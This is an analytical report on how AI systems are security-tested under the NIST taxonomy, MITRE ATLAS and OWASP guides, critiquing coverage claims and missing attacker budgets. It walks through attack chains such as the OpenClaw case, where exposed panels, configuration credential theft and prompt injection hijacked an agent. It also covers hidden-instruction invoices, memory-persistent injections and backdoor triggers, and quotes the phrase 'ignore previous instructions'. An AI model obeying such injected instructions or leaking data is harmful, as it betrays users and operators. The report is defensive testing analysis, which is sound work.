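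Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Testing therefore cannot establish that a model is safe from every prompt. They argue that testing is still useful because closing off many routes can raise the difficulty of an attack above the attackers' "threshold of effort or capability". That is a sensible aim, but developers can only tell whether they have reached it by measuring how much effort an attack takes.

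A recommendation on privacy comes closer to a measurable test. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much an attacker can learn about any one person's record, and a parameter called ε sets that limit. In the basic definition, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million, so the guarantee alone is very loose. The real leakage may be much smaller, because the theory assumes the worst case.

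Vassilev and colleagues recommend privacy auditing, in which testers attack the system and measure how much it reveals. The testers can plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and try to detect them from the model's output. If the attack flags planted records 20 times as often as records that were not in the data, then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, leaving aside sampling error. A buyer can compare this number with the developer's promise. But it is only a lower bound, and a weak attack produces a lower one, which makes the system look more private than it is. Vassilev and colleagues leave the number of canaries and the choice of attack to the tester, so the result depends on the tester's effort.

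### People and automated tools

Vassilev and colleagues write that evaluations of a generative model "can include" expert red teaming and bug bounties alongside broad automated assessments. They do not explain who counts as an expert, how many experts are needed or when a developer should prefer human testers to automated assessments.

Vassilev and colleagues give some reasons to expect automation to take over part of the work. In automated red teaming, nobody has to refine an attack by hand. Crescendo, a gradual attack over several turns, started as a manual technique, and a language model can now run it. None of this research compares people with programs on equal terms, and Vassilev and colleagues don't claim that it does. A developer could use only automated tools and still follow all their advice on testing generative models.

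### A common language and its gaps

A security manager might read the taxonomy and still not know which test to run or what result would be good enough. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk tolerance because the right level depends on the application. For example, a retailer whose chatbot fails against 3% of attacks could not use the taxonomy to determine whether that rate is acceptable. They also deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system, given the attacks and the limits of the countermeasures.

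The reply is that the taxonomy was never meant to be a test. When Vassilev and colleagues announced the first public draft in March 2023, they said its purpose was to inform other standards and practice guides by establishing a common language. Co-author Hyrum Anderson says in Cisco's article that taxonomies "organize our understanding of attack methods, capabilities, and objectives" and improve communication in a fast-moving field.

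This is a good answer to the objection as stated. A single set of test conditions for fraud detectors and chatbots would be wrong for at least one of them. Shared names are also useful in themselves, because without them one supplier's "prompt injection test" may cover doctored files while another's covers only typed messages, and a customer could not easily tell.

However, a common language for attacks should include terms for the factors that change the results. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks and the far more successful ones that CAISI's red teamers developed for the same agent would both fall under NISTAML.015, with the same goal and capability. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods, and they call for standardised benchmarks. A sixth dimension for attacker effort and glossary entries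 for "adaptive attack" and "attacker budget" would have helped with this and served the taxonomy's stated purpose without prescribing any tests.

### The 2026 draft and other NIST guidance

Vassilev and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for decisions about risk, including a NIST risk profile for generative AI and draft NIST guidance on preventing the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build applications. The draft covers evaluations before a model's release. NIST published the risk profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024, eight months before the index appeared, so it could not have included test conditions for the index numbers.

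When NIST released the 2025 edition, it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next version took longer. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on AI agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. NIST's announcement lists the same kinds of dimension as before: learning methods, life-cycle stages, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not include effort. The stated purpose is still to inform other standards by establishing a common language. The comment period runs until 18 December, which leaves two more weeks to ask NIST to include the attacker's budget in the final version.

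NIST is also moving away from treating a system as secure after a single test. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev and colleagues had warned in 2025 that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or further training can change the result. A test report would therefore need to state the date, the system version and the testing effort, and a standard would need to specify when to repeat the test.

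## MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of observed and demonstrated attacks

MITRE's fact sheet describes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as a knowledge base that draws on "real-world attack observations" and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The NIST taxonomy, by contrast, is built mainly from research papers. Both name attacks, but ATLAS also shows where an attack fits in a longer break-in and sometimes who has carried it out.

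### From a threat matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's much larger catalog of how intruders attack ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2021) relaunched the matrix as ATLAS the following June, with 14 of its 16 tactics taken from ATT&CK.

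ATLAS also takes its vocabulary from ATT&CK:

- A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as Exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out.
- A technique is a way of achieving that aim. LLM Prompt Injection is a technique.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, such as indirect prompt injection through a doctored invoice.
- A mitigation is a defensive measure against particular techniques, such as having a person approve an agent's actions.
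- A case study is an account of one attack, told as a series of steps that each correspond to a technique.

The matrix shows each tactic as a column with its techniques underneath, and a technique can appear in more than one column. In the data file for release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) still links 14 of the 16 tactics to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways to gain access to a model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

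### Growth and the turn to agents

| | June 2021 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | about 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | about 69 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 57 |

The figures for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and most of those for August 2026 come from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, reports 170 techniques and 35 mitigations. The 170 must include sub-techniques, because AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a copy of the May release, has only 101 techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the totals have probably risen since the summer.

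Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE and the security company Zenity added techniques for planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing passwords stored in that configuration. A month later MITRE added the tactic Lateral Movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others, and noted that agents often have more permissions than ordinary users. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies by April 2026. One addition from March covers instructions that make an agent waste its owner's money, such as a request to summarise the same text a thousand times.

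According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, also has AI-focused techniques. A team that tests an agent may therefore need to consult both catalogs.

### A case study, step by step

In January 2026 a security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw exposed on the public internet. OpenClaw, then called ClawdBot, is a personal AI assistant that runs on its user's own devices and can act in connected applications. The record of the case has ten steps and ten techniques, according to a copy in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*. In a February report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) gives a shorter summary, which corresponds roughly to this chain:

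1. The researcher located the exposed panels from outside. This falls under the tactic Reconnaissance.
2. An exposed panel gave him a way into the agent (Initial Access).
3. He read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for connected applications. The matching technique is Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, under the tactic Credential Access.
4. He typed instructions to the agent in its chat window. The closest entry is direct prompt injection, under Execution.
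5. The agent used its skills, which are add-ons that let it perform tasks, and this gave him full administrator rights inside the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran. The closest entry is AI Agent Tool Invocation.

A test that only sent jailbreak prompts to the underlying language model would have missed the first three steps, because the weakness was in how people had set up the agent. This is a good reason to describe attacks as chains of techniques rather than as a flat list. But the case provides little evidence about how well the model resists manipulation, since nothing in MITRE's summary suggests that the researcher had to get past a filter or overcome a refusal.

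The other three OpenClaw cases in the report were also the work of researchers. In one, they hid a malicious prompt in a skill, uploaded it to a public registry, and exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports that the skill was then downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, but does not say in the summary how many of those downloads would have led to a successful attack.

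MITRE published the report on 9 February, six days after the last of the four cases, which is very fast compared with the NIST taxonomy. Because it published so quickly, MITRE still listed the mitigations for some techniques as under investigation.

### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity label that records the strongest kind of evidence for it:

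| Label | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Reconstructing training data from a model's confidence scores |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system | Flooding an AI service with requests |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | Copying a private model by querying it repeatedly |

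MITRE separates incidents from demonstrations and labels the O'Reilly case an "exercise". Other descriptions of the case studies often exaggerate by presenting them all as real attacks. CyberDefenders calls them "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and EC-Council counts 57 "real-world case studies".

A "realized" label is strong evidence that an attack is possible outside the laboratory. But MITRE can apply it after a single incident, so it doesn't show how often the attack occurs. The label also applies to the technique, not to any particular target. In the OpenClaw report, for example, MITRE marks exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized, although researchers carried out all four cases.

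MITRE suggests in the same report that teams can use maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is reasonable for deciding what to test first, but the proxy is rough because incidents reach ATLAS only if somebody notices and reports them. Attackers have little reason to publicise a method that works, and companies may prefer not to disclose that they were attacked. A technique labelled "feasible" may therefore be rare or just hard to detect.

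The labels also don't show how often an attack succeeds. A case study normally records an attack that worked, without the failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate. The labels don't specify the defences in place either, so a jailbreak that worked on an unprotected model in 2023 and one that got past several layers of filters in 2026 would both count as evidence for the same technique.

### Altering data by hand

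The technique Craft Adversarial Data covers inputs that an attacker has modified to make a model fail. MITRE notes that attackers typically keep the change too small for a person to notice, but that this is not always necessary. Such a limit on the size of the change is a perturbation budget. The entry describes no similar limit on the attacker's effort.

MITRE lists five sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | How the attacker works | Maturity |
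|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization | Calculates the change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Searches for the change by querying the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Transfer | Develops the change on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification | Alters the input by hand, by trial and error | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds a signal that a poisoned model has learned to obey | Demonstrated |

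Manual Modification is the only one of these methods that MITRE has linked to a real incident. This is consistent with the low-tech attacks on a phishing detector and a face recognition service described in the NIST taxonomy. Criminals may also use optimisation without it being recorded, since handmade attacks may be easier to recognise afterwards. But a developer who tests a fraud detector only with optimisation software would leave out the only method with a record of real use.

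The fraudster who keeps changing the amount of a payment is nearly a textbook case of Manual Modification. MITRE describes attackers who use trial and error until they find an input that works. That stopping rule suits a criminal, but it gives a tester no guidance on when to stop if nothing works.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

MITRE divides LLM Prompt Injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. In the triggered form, an action or event in the victim's system sets off a hidden instruction. A supplier who uses these sub-techniques has to specify which form it means, which avoids the ambiguity of NISTAML.018.

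Jailbreaks have a separate entry, so a tester may have to record a message twice if it is also a prompt injection.

The tactics inherited from ATT&CK suit these attacks less well. MITRE places prompt injection under Execution, which it defines as running malicious code. It places jailbreaks under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, and defines the latter as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. A customer who persuades a chatbot to explain how to forge a receipt has not run any code or hidden from a malware detector. The classification makes more sense for agents, because a successful injection can make the agent run commands on a computer.

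### Adaptation, effort and testers

ATLAS describes adaptation as normal behaviour for an attacker. MITRE defines AI Attack Staging as using knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor the attack. MITRE's entry *Adversarial AI Attacks* adds that attackers may develop custom attacks for the victim's model. These passages describe what attackers do but contain no instruction for testers to do the same, so adaptive attacks rank as "mentioned" on the four-step scale.

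MITRE mentions the effort an attack takes only in passing. It writes that black-box attacks generally need more queries than white-box ones, and that attackers can check whether an attack works with "a minimal number of queries". It does not quantify these remarks in attempts or hours.

Human attackers also rank as "mentioned" because the matrix has an entry called Manual Modification. However, MITRE assigns that entry only to predictive AI, so a retailer that filters the matrix for generative AI would not see it.

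ATLAS's mitigations are advice to defenders, so they could have gone further on testing. The ones EC-Council lists for prompt injection are guardrails, guidelines for the model and logging, which are all things to build or switch on. One long-standing mitigation, Validate AI Model, does advise developers to test a model, for example for backdoor triggers, but it doesn't set an attacker budget or call for human testers.

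### Planning an exercise with ATLAS

Security teams use ATLAS to plan emulation exercises, in which testers imitate a known kind of attacker. They can begin with a threat model, which describes what might go wrong and through which parts of the system. ETSI recommends ATLAS for this purpose. The OpenClaw community's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the agent, its messaging channels and its marketplace for skills.

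The team can then filter the matrix by type of system and by maturity, choose techniques, and arrange them in a plausible order. For the retailer's chatbot, the team might plan to find out which file types it accepts, upload an invoice with a hidden instruction, and check whether the chatbot sends out the customer's address. MITRE provides a web application called Navigator for marking up the matrix and a Knowledge Graph for exploring connections between entries.

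MITRE has also begun to automate the exercises. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks, which are scripts that set up and run a scenario. One of the first covers prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Users can choose which model a playbook runs against, and MITRE plans to connect the code to Caldera, its software for automating attack exercises.

The choice of model makes the playbooks convenient, but it also creates the risk that a playbook with fixed prompts will give a strong model a clean result, as attacks replayed from a weaker model did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. To avoid this, the team would have to rewrite the prompts after seeing how the target responds.

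The team makes most of the decisions that affect the result. It must write the hidden instruction, choose how many versions to try and how often to repeat each one, and decide whether the testers may inspect the filter. It must also define success, because if the chatbot reads out the hidden instruction but refuses to follow it, one team may record a pass and another a partial failure.

### What "ATLAS coverage" means

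Companies often summarise this kind of work as coverage, the share of techniques they have tested or can detect. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the security company Onyx Security, for instance, lists measuring detection coverage among the uses of ATLAS. Companies usually present coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with covered techniques in green.

MITRE's own researchers have criticised such heatmaps for ATT&CK. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) notes that attackers can carry out one technique in several ways, which she calls implementations. To create a scheduled task in Windows, for example, an intruder can use a command-line program, edit the registry or use one of several other methods. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer reports coverage of 2/8, where a heatmap would just show green. She also scores how hard each detection is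 to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. On testing, SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) similarly argues that a detection rule that catches one tool but misses another with the same function has recognised only the first tool.

The problem is worse for attacks on language models. A Windows technique may have eight implementations, but nobody can list every wording of a prompt injection. A tester could sort the wordings into groups, such as hidden text, other languages and instructions split across files, and report how many groups the test included. That count would still not show how much effort went into each group.

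Suppose two suppliers of chatbots both mark indirect prompt injection as covered:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 1 well-known example | 40, rewritten after studying the filter |
| Attempts per file | 1 | 25 |
| Testers | A script | Two specialists and a search program |
| Entry on the heatmap | Green | Green |

Supplier A's test is nearly useless for a strong model. At the 0.5% success rate per attempt that Dziemian and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt would fail 199 times out of 200. The heatmap also doesn't show whether attacks were ready-made or tailored, because both fill the same cell.

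Coverage percentages are also hard to interpret. The matrix includes entries that a developer can hardly test on a chatbot, such as searching conference proceedings for information about the victim. A supplier can change the percentage by leaving these out or counting them as covered. The percentage also depends on the release. A supplier who had tested all 112 techniques and sub-techniques in the September 2025 version would have covered only about two-thirds of the 170 in the August 2026 count, without any change to the product.

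Coverage is still useful for finding omissions. If the cell for indirect prompt injection is empty, the retailer knows that nobody has tried a doctored invoice and can ask for that test before buying. For a green cell, the retailer should ask for the test record, including the ATLAS release, the attacks used, the number of attempts and whether the testers adapted to the defences.

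## OWASP's language-model risk list and testing guides

ATLAS has about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, more than most companies could test. OWASP's much shorter Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications ranks ten kinds of security risk and gives advice on each. Suppliers often advertise tests based on this list, although OWASP publishes its testing guidance separately.

### The ten risks in the 2026 edition

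The current edition dates from 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits it to hundreds of AI security experts and says it is for developers, architects, security teams and their managers. The first edition appeared in August 2023, and the previous one, known as the 2025 edition, in November 2024. Citadelo, a penetration-testing company, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the document has grown from 46 pages to 122. All ten categories from the 2025 edition remain, one under a new name, but eight changed position.

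| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | How it could affect the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | A doctored invoice makes the chatbot send out a customer's address |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The chatbot shows one customer another customer's order |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The chatbot's account can issue refunds of any size |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | The retailer builds on a downloaded model that somebody has tampered with |
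| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody plants false refund rules in the documents the chatbot consults |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | An attacker runs up the computing bill with expensive requests |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The chatbot invents a returns policy and a customer relies on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | The chatbot reveals its standing instructions |
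| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search system behind the chatbot fetches another customer's files |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | An answer contains code that runs in an employee's browser |

Prompt injection is a method of attack, but some other entries on the list are not. Excessive agency is a design fault in which the model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, because a model can be wrong on its own. Adversarial testing therefore covers only part of the list. The retailer needs ordinary testing to find out how often the chatbot misstates the returns policy to honest customers.

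The entries also overlap, so an attack using a single uploaded file can fall under three of the ten. If the doctored invoice works, it counts as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and also as excessive agency if the chatbot had no need to send messages to strangers.

### A vote and 6,639 incidents

Anyone can suggest changes to the list through its public repository. Before 2026, the order depended on a vote among practitioners. For the new edition, the project leaders also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. The leaders gave the vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one-quarter, so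 that one unusual year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The practitioners' vote and the incident counts differed most on two entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incident count and finished seventh.

The published weights don't fully explain this order. In a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked similarly in the vote and the incidents, would take first place with a score of about 2 if it came second in both. The leaders presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more than one place.

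The project leaders attribute the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes their reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells security-testing software, goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and concludes that "the defenses are working".

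This is possible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried or if victims had not noticed. Determined people can get past the defences, since entrants in the contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues hijacked agents built on all 13 models.

Vulnerability databases are also a poor source for counting attacks, because they mostly record product flaws. Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. A single crafted email could make the assistant leak data without the user doing anything. EchoLeak has one entry in such a database, regardless of whether or how often criminals used it.

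The ranking is good evidence of what practitioners across many companies consider urgent. It doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, or how much more urgent one risk is than the next. A risk can also drop in the ranking without becoming smaller. Improper output handling fell five places although its scope grew, which the security engineer Advait Patel described to ReversingLabs as "a relative move on a crowded list". A retailer whose chatbot writes directly into web pages could reasonably rank this risk first.

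Many contributors and sponsors sell security products, so they have an interest in which risks rank highly. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), for example, a co-founder of Zenity, an AI-agent security company, welcomes the rise of excessive agency to third place and says it shows companies "where to start". The incidents supported the vote in this case, so the commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the result, but earlier editions did not check the vote against incidents.

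### The prompt injection entry

*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition of OWASP's list, defines the risk more broadly than most sources do. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas MITRE lists the two separately. It also includes accidental cases, such as when a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model to polish a CV.

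The last of the entry's seven recommended measures is to "Conduct adversarial testing and attack simulations". Developers should regularly run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and simulated breaches, treating the model as an untrusted user to test whether trust boundaries and access controls hold.

The entry gives no other advice on testing. The guide is voluntary, and this advice ranks as "recommended" on the four-step scale. The entry does not mention adapting attacks to the defences, the number of attempts, a pass threshold or the testers' skills, and it does not define "regularly". A retailer could therefore run the same short script once a year and say it followed the advice.

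The nine example scenarios are more useful to a tester. Eight are deliberate attacks, including instructions split across a CV, instructions hidden in an image, requests in other languages or in code, and a string of apparently meaningless characters at the end of a prompt. A test that included all of these would be much more varied than one built around "ignore previous instructions". However, the scenarios are illustrations and do not include exact inputs or pass criteria.

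The 2026 edition extends the entry to instructions hidden in audio and video, and to injections that persist in an agent's memory. Respan, a company that sells automated red teaming, points out that an injection stored in memory can affect every later session that reads it. Testers who reset the agent after each attempt would miss this. To catch it, they would have to plant the instruction in one session and look for its effects in a later one.

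### Testing what a fooled model can do

Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed largely avoidable if developers were careful enough. He now considers it unavoidable. The 2026 edition therefore advises developers to give up on making the model impossible to fool, and to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage.

This makes the older advice to treat the model as an untrusted user more important, because it leads to a different kind of test. To check the chatbot's 50-euro refund limit, a tester can log in with the chatbot's own account and request 5,000 euros from the payment system, rather than try to talk the chatbot into a larger refund. If ordinary software enforces the limit, it will refuse every time, however an attacker words a prompt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth makes the same point in the ReversingLabs article, saying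 that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

For a fixed rule like this, one attempt per route to the payment system may be enough. The attacker budget matters far less than in a test of the model itself, and new jailbreaks will not make the result out of date.

Many harms can't be contained this way. If a customer persuades the chatbot to explain how to forge a receipt, the answer itself is the harm, and restricting the chatbot's permissions wouldn't prevent it. The doctored invoice is a harder case because the chatbot needs the customer's address to help with deliveries, so the retailer can't just take away its access. Blocking outgoing email would prevent one kind of leak, but a scenario in the 2025 entry describes another, in which hidden text on a web page makes the model insert an image whose URL leaks the private conversation. Testers looking for such leaks still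 need to make repeated attempts and adapt their attacks to the defences.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agrees with the principle of containing damage but told ReversingLabs that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. He argues that an agent generates its behaviour anew on each run, so nobody can inspect and approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and correct their causes. His objection is a good reason to keep testing after release. It is a weaker argument against a hard limit on refunds, because such a limit doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

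### The Top 10 as a test scope

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use the list as a coverage checklist for red teaming, and ETSI advises developers to test a chatbot against it. PromptShield, a security vendor, tells developers that purchasing departments will ask about the list and that auditors will use it when a company prepares for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

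This demand has led to some loose advertising. Citadelo asks readers whether they want their AI "tested according to the latest OWASP TOP 10 methodology". Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* presents a set of products that "addresses nine" of the ten risks in the 2025 list. Trend Micro's claim is about protection rather than testing, but a buyer might take either claim to mean that the supplier had met a standard.

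OWASP's repository page describes the list as a "standard awareness document" and a "starting point" for people new to the subject. "Standard" here means something like "widely used", since the list contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail. Citadelo therefore has no "Top 10 methodology" to follow. Citadelo's testers may still do excellent work, but the list's name is not evidence that they do.

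OWASP, auditors and large customers also blur the difference. In its September announcement, OWASP quoted a director of the security company PromptArmor, who credits the organisation with resources that "set the industry standard for secure AI". Respan observes that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline even though it has no legal force. Using the list to decide what to test fits its purpose, but a supplier goes too far when it presents the list as proof of how well it tested.

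Turning the list into a test plan requires deciding what to try for each entry. Ramdan, whose company sells penetration tests, suggests testing for sensitive information disclosure by planting secrets and trying to extract them, and for excessive agency by trying to bypass approval steps. He recommends combining automated tools with manual attacks, because the most damaging failures often result from a chain of weaknesses in several categories. A team that tests the ten entries one at a time could miss such a chain.

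A tester who has only a chat window cannot test some entries. Respan notes that supply chain and poisoning tests require access to the systems the developer uses to build the model and collect its data. A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Respan advises testers to report such categories as untested rather than passed.

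Respan also warns that a resistance rate "summarizes one run against one scope with one budget", which is unusually frank for a supplier that sells such rates. But its product also condenses each campaign into a letter grade, which doesn't show the budget and can decide whether a release goes ahead.

The retailer should also ask which edition a supplier used. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. Ramdan found in mid-November that the list's main web page still showed the 2025 entries. Two suppliers could therefore test for different risks under the same number and both cite an OWASP page.

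OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. The LLM list covers models used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act by using tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools or carry information between sessions, and what it can write to. The retailer's chatbot can approve refunds, so the agentic list applies to it at least partly. A supplier who tested it only against the LLM list would miss risks that matter to the retailer.

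OWASP offers a directory of AI security products, with a section on red teaming, to help buyers find a supplier. A buyer still has to ask each supplier how it tests, because one that replays a fixed set of prompts could advertise the same ten OWASP risk categories as one that adapts its attacks. Respan, for instance, says that its software studies how the target refuses requests and then changes tactics in response. This is an adaptive attack in the sense used by Nasr and colleagues, although no person needs to devise it.

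### The GenAI Red Teaming Guide

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) appeared as version 1.0 in January 2025. It addresses a wide audience, from red-team practitioners to business leaders, and divides the work into four areas. For the retailer's chatbot they might look like this:

- *Model evaluation:* try to get the underlying language model to explain how to forge a receipt.
- *Implementation testing:* try to get a doctored invoice past the retailer's filter.
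- *Infrastructure assessment:* look for exposed control panels or stored passwords on the servers that run the chatbot.
- *Runtime behaviour analysis:* watch how the finished chatbot behaves in use, including its refunds and messages.

This is broader than the jailbreak contests, which focused on the models and on agents in simulated settings. Infrastructure assessment, for example, would cover the exposed OpenClaw panels.

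The guide also covers risks beyond security. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, summarises its risk groups as security, privacy and robustness; toxicity and harmful interactions; and bias and misinformation. For systems with several agents, the guide highlights attacks that pass from one agent to the next and agents that bypass permissions by working through others. It recommends threat modelling as a main activity and refers readers to ATLAS for it.

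Threat modelling makes a test more specific, since the team has to think about this chatbot's invoices and refunds before choosing any attacks, but it doesn't make the test adaptive. A team could write 20 doctored invoices from a careful threat model and stop when the filter rejected them all. In an adaptive test, the team would study the rejections and try again. CAISI's experiment showed how much trying again can matter, so a customer who orders a test based on the guide should ask for adaptive testing in the contract.

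OWASP is still working toward a common method for these exercises. Its *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page states that the initiative "will provide a standardized methodology", with benchmarks and tools. Until it does, two teams can follow the same guide and still report results that a buyer can't compare.

### The AI Testing Guide

The AI Testing Guide contains individual test cases, so it is closer to a test method. Version 1 came out in November 2025. mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing* counts 44 test cases across the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The guide covers trustworthiness in general, including fairness and privacy as well as security. OWASP classes it as an incubator project and lists 24 contributors, so it is a much smaller undertaking than the Top 10.

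Each test case has an identifier, such as AITG-APP-01 for prompt injection. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, recommends running that test before release, then continuously monitoring the system for evasion attempts once it is in use. A supplier who reports a result for AITG-APP-01 is at least referring to a test, whereas "LLM01" refers only to a risk.

Practical DevSecOps describes a test for training data leaks that relies on distinctive tokens in the data. Testers question the finished model and search its answers for these tokens. Whether they find one depends on their effort, but if one appears, they have "definitive proof" that the model leaks training data.

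A token in the output proves leakage, but if none appears, the model may be safe, or the testers may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones. If each question has an independent 1% chance of drawing out a token, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% after 10 questions and 95% after 300. A report of "no leakage found" therefore means little unless it gives the number of questions. The same applies to the privacy audits with planted records that the NIST taxonomy recommends.

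A skill by mastepanoski packages the guide's 44 test cases for AI agents, which can run them with ready-made attack inputs. This is cheap and easy to repeat after every change to the system, an advantage over an annual visit from specialists. But nobody has to devise an attack, and developers can tune their filters to the public test cases. A system that passes may therefore be no harder to break with an attack that isn't in the guide.

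The bank's fraud detector is not a language model, so the Top 10 for LLM Applications does not cover it, but OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* does. This guide describes a general approach to testing, suggests strategies for several important threats, and reviews separate sets of tools for predictive and generative AI. It leaves out conventional penetration testing because other guides cover it, so a bank would also need one of those to check the servers that run the detector.

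### The AI Security Verification Standard

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes closest to a formal standard. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters, according to the assurance company LRQA, which range from training data to monitoring and include one on adversarial robustness. An accompanying research wiki covers 191 requirements. LRQA argues that many organisations have policies and risk assessments for AI but lack "repeatable proof" that their safeguards withstand realistic attacks, and that AISVS helps provide it.

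In a preface to the standard from before version 1.0, OWASP planned to achieve this by requiring that an assessor be able to validate conformance objectively "through testing, inspection, or audit" and by excluding "subjective or aspirational guidance". These conditions resemble the ISO/IEC rule that a standard may contain only verifiable requirements, and they would rule out the loose wording of the 2025 prompt injection entry.

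A requirement can be verifiable and still be easy to meet. An invented example is "Verify that the developer tests the model against adversarial inputs before each release." An auditor could check this objectively from a dated test log, but a developer who had tried only three old jailbreaks would pass. Whether AISVS supplies the proof that LRQA wants therefore depends on how fully each requirement specifies the attacks to be tested. An assessor using the chapter on adversarial robustness should record the attacks, the number of attempts and the testers' access next to every pass.

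The standard has three verification levels, which SourcePulse's *AISVS by OWASP* describes as ranging from essential baselines to high-assurance environments. Levels like these would be a natural place to set attacker budgets. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about opening times might be tested with a few hours of automated attacks, and one that can move money with several weeks of work by specialists.

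AISVS also handles changes between editions better than the Top 10 does. OWASP locks the text of each version on release and advises anyone citing a requirement to include the version number. If the retailer's contract cites a requirement from version 1.0, the supplier can't later claim to have tested a different requirement with the same number.

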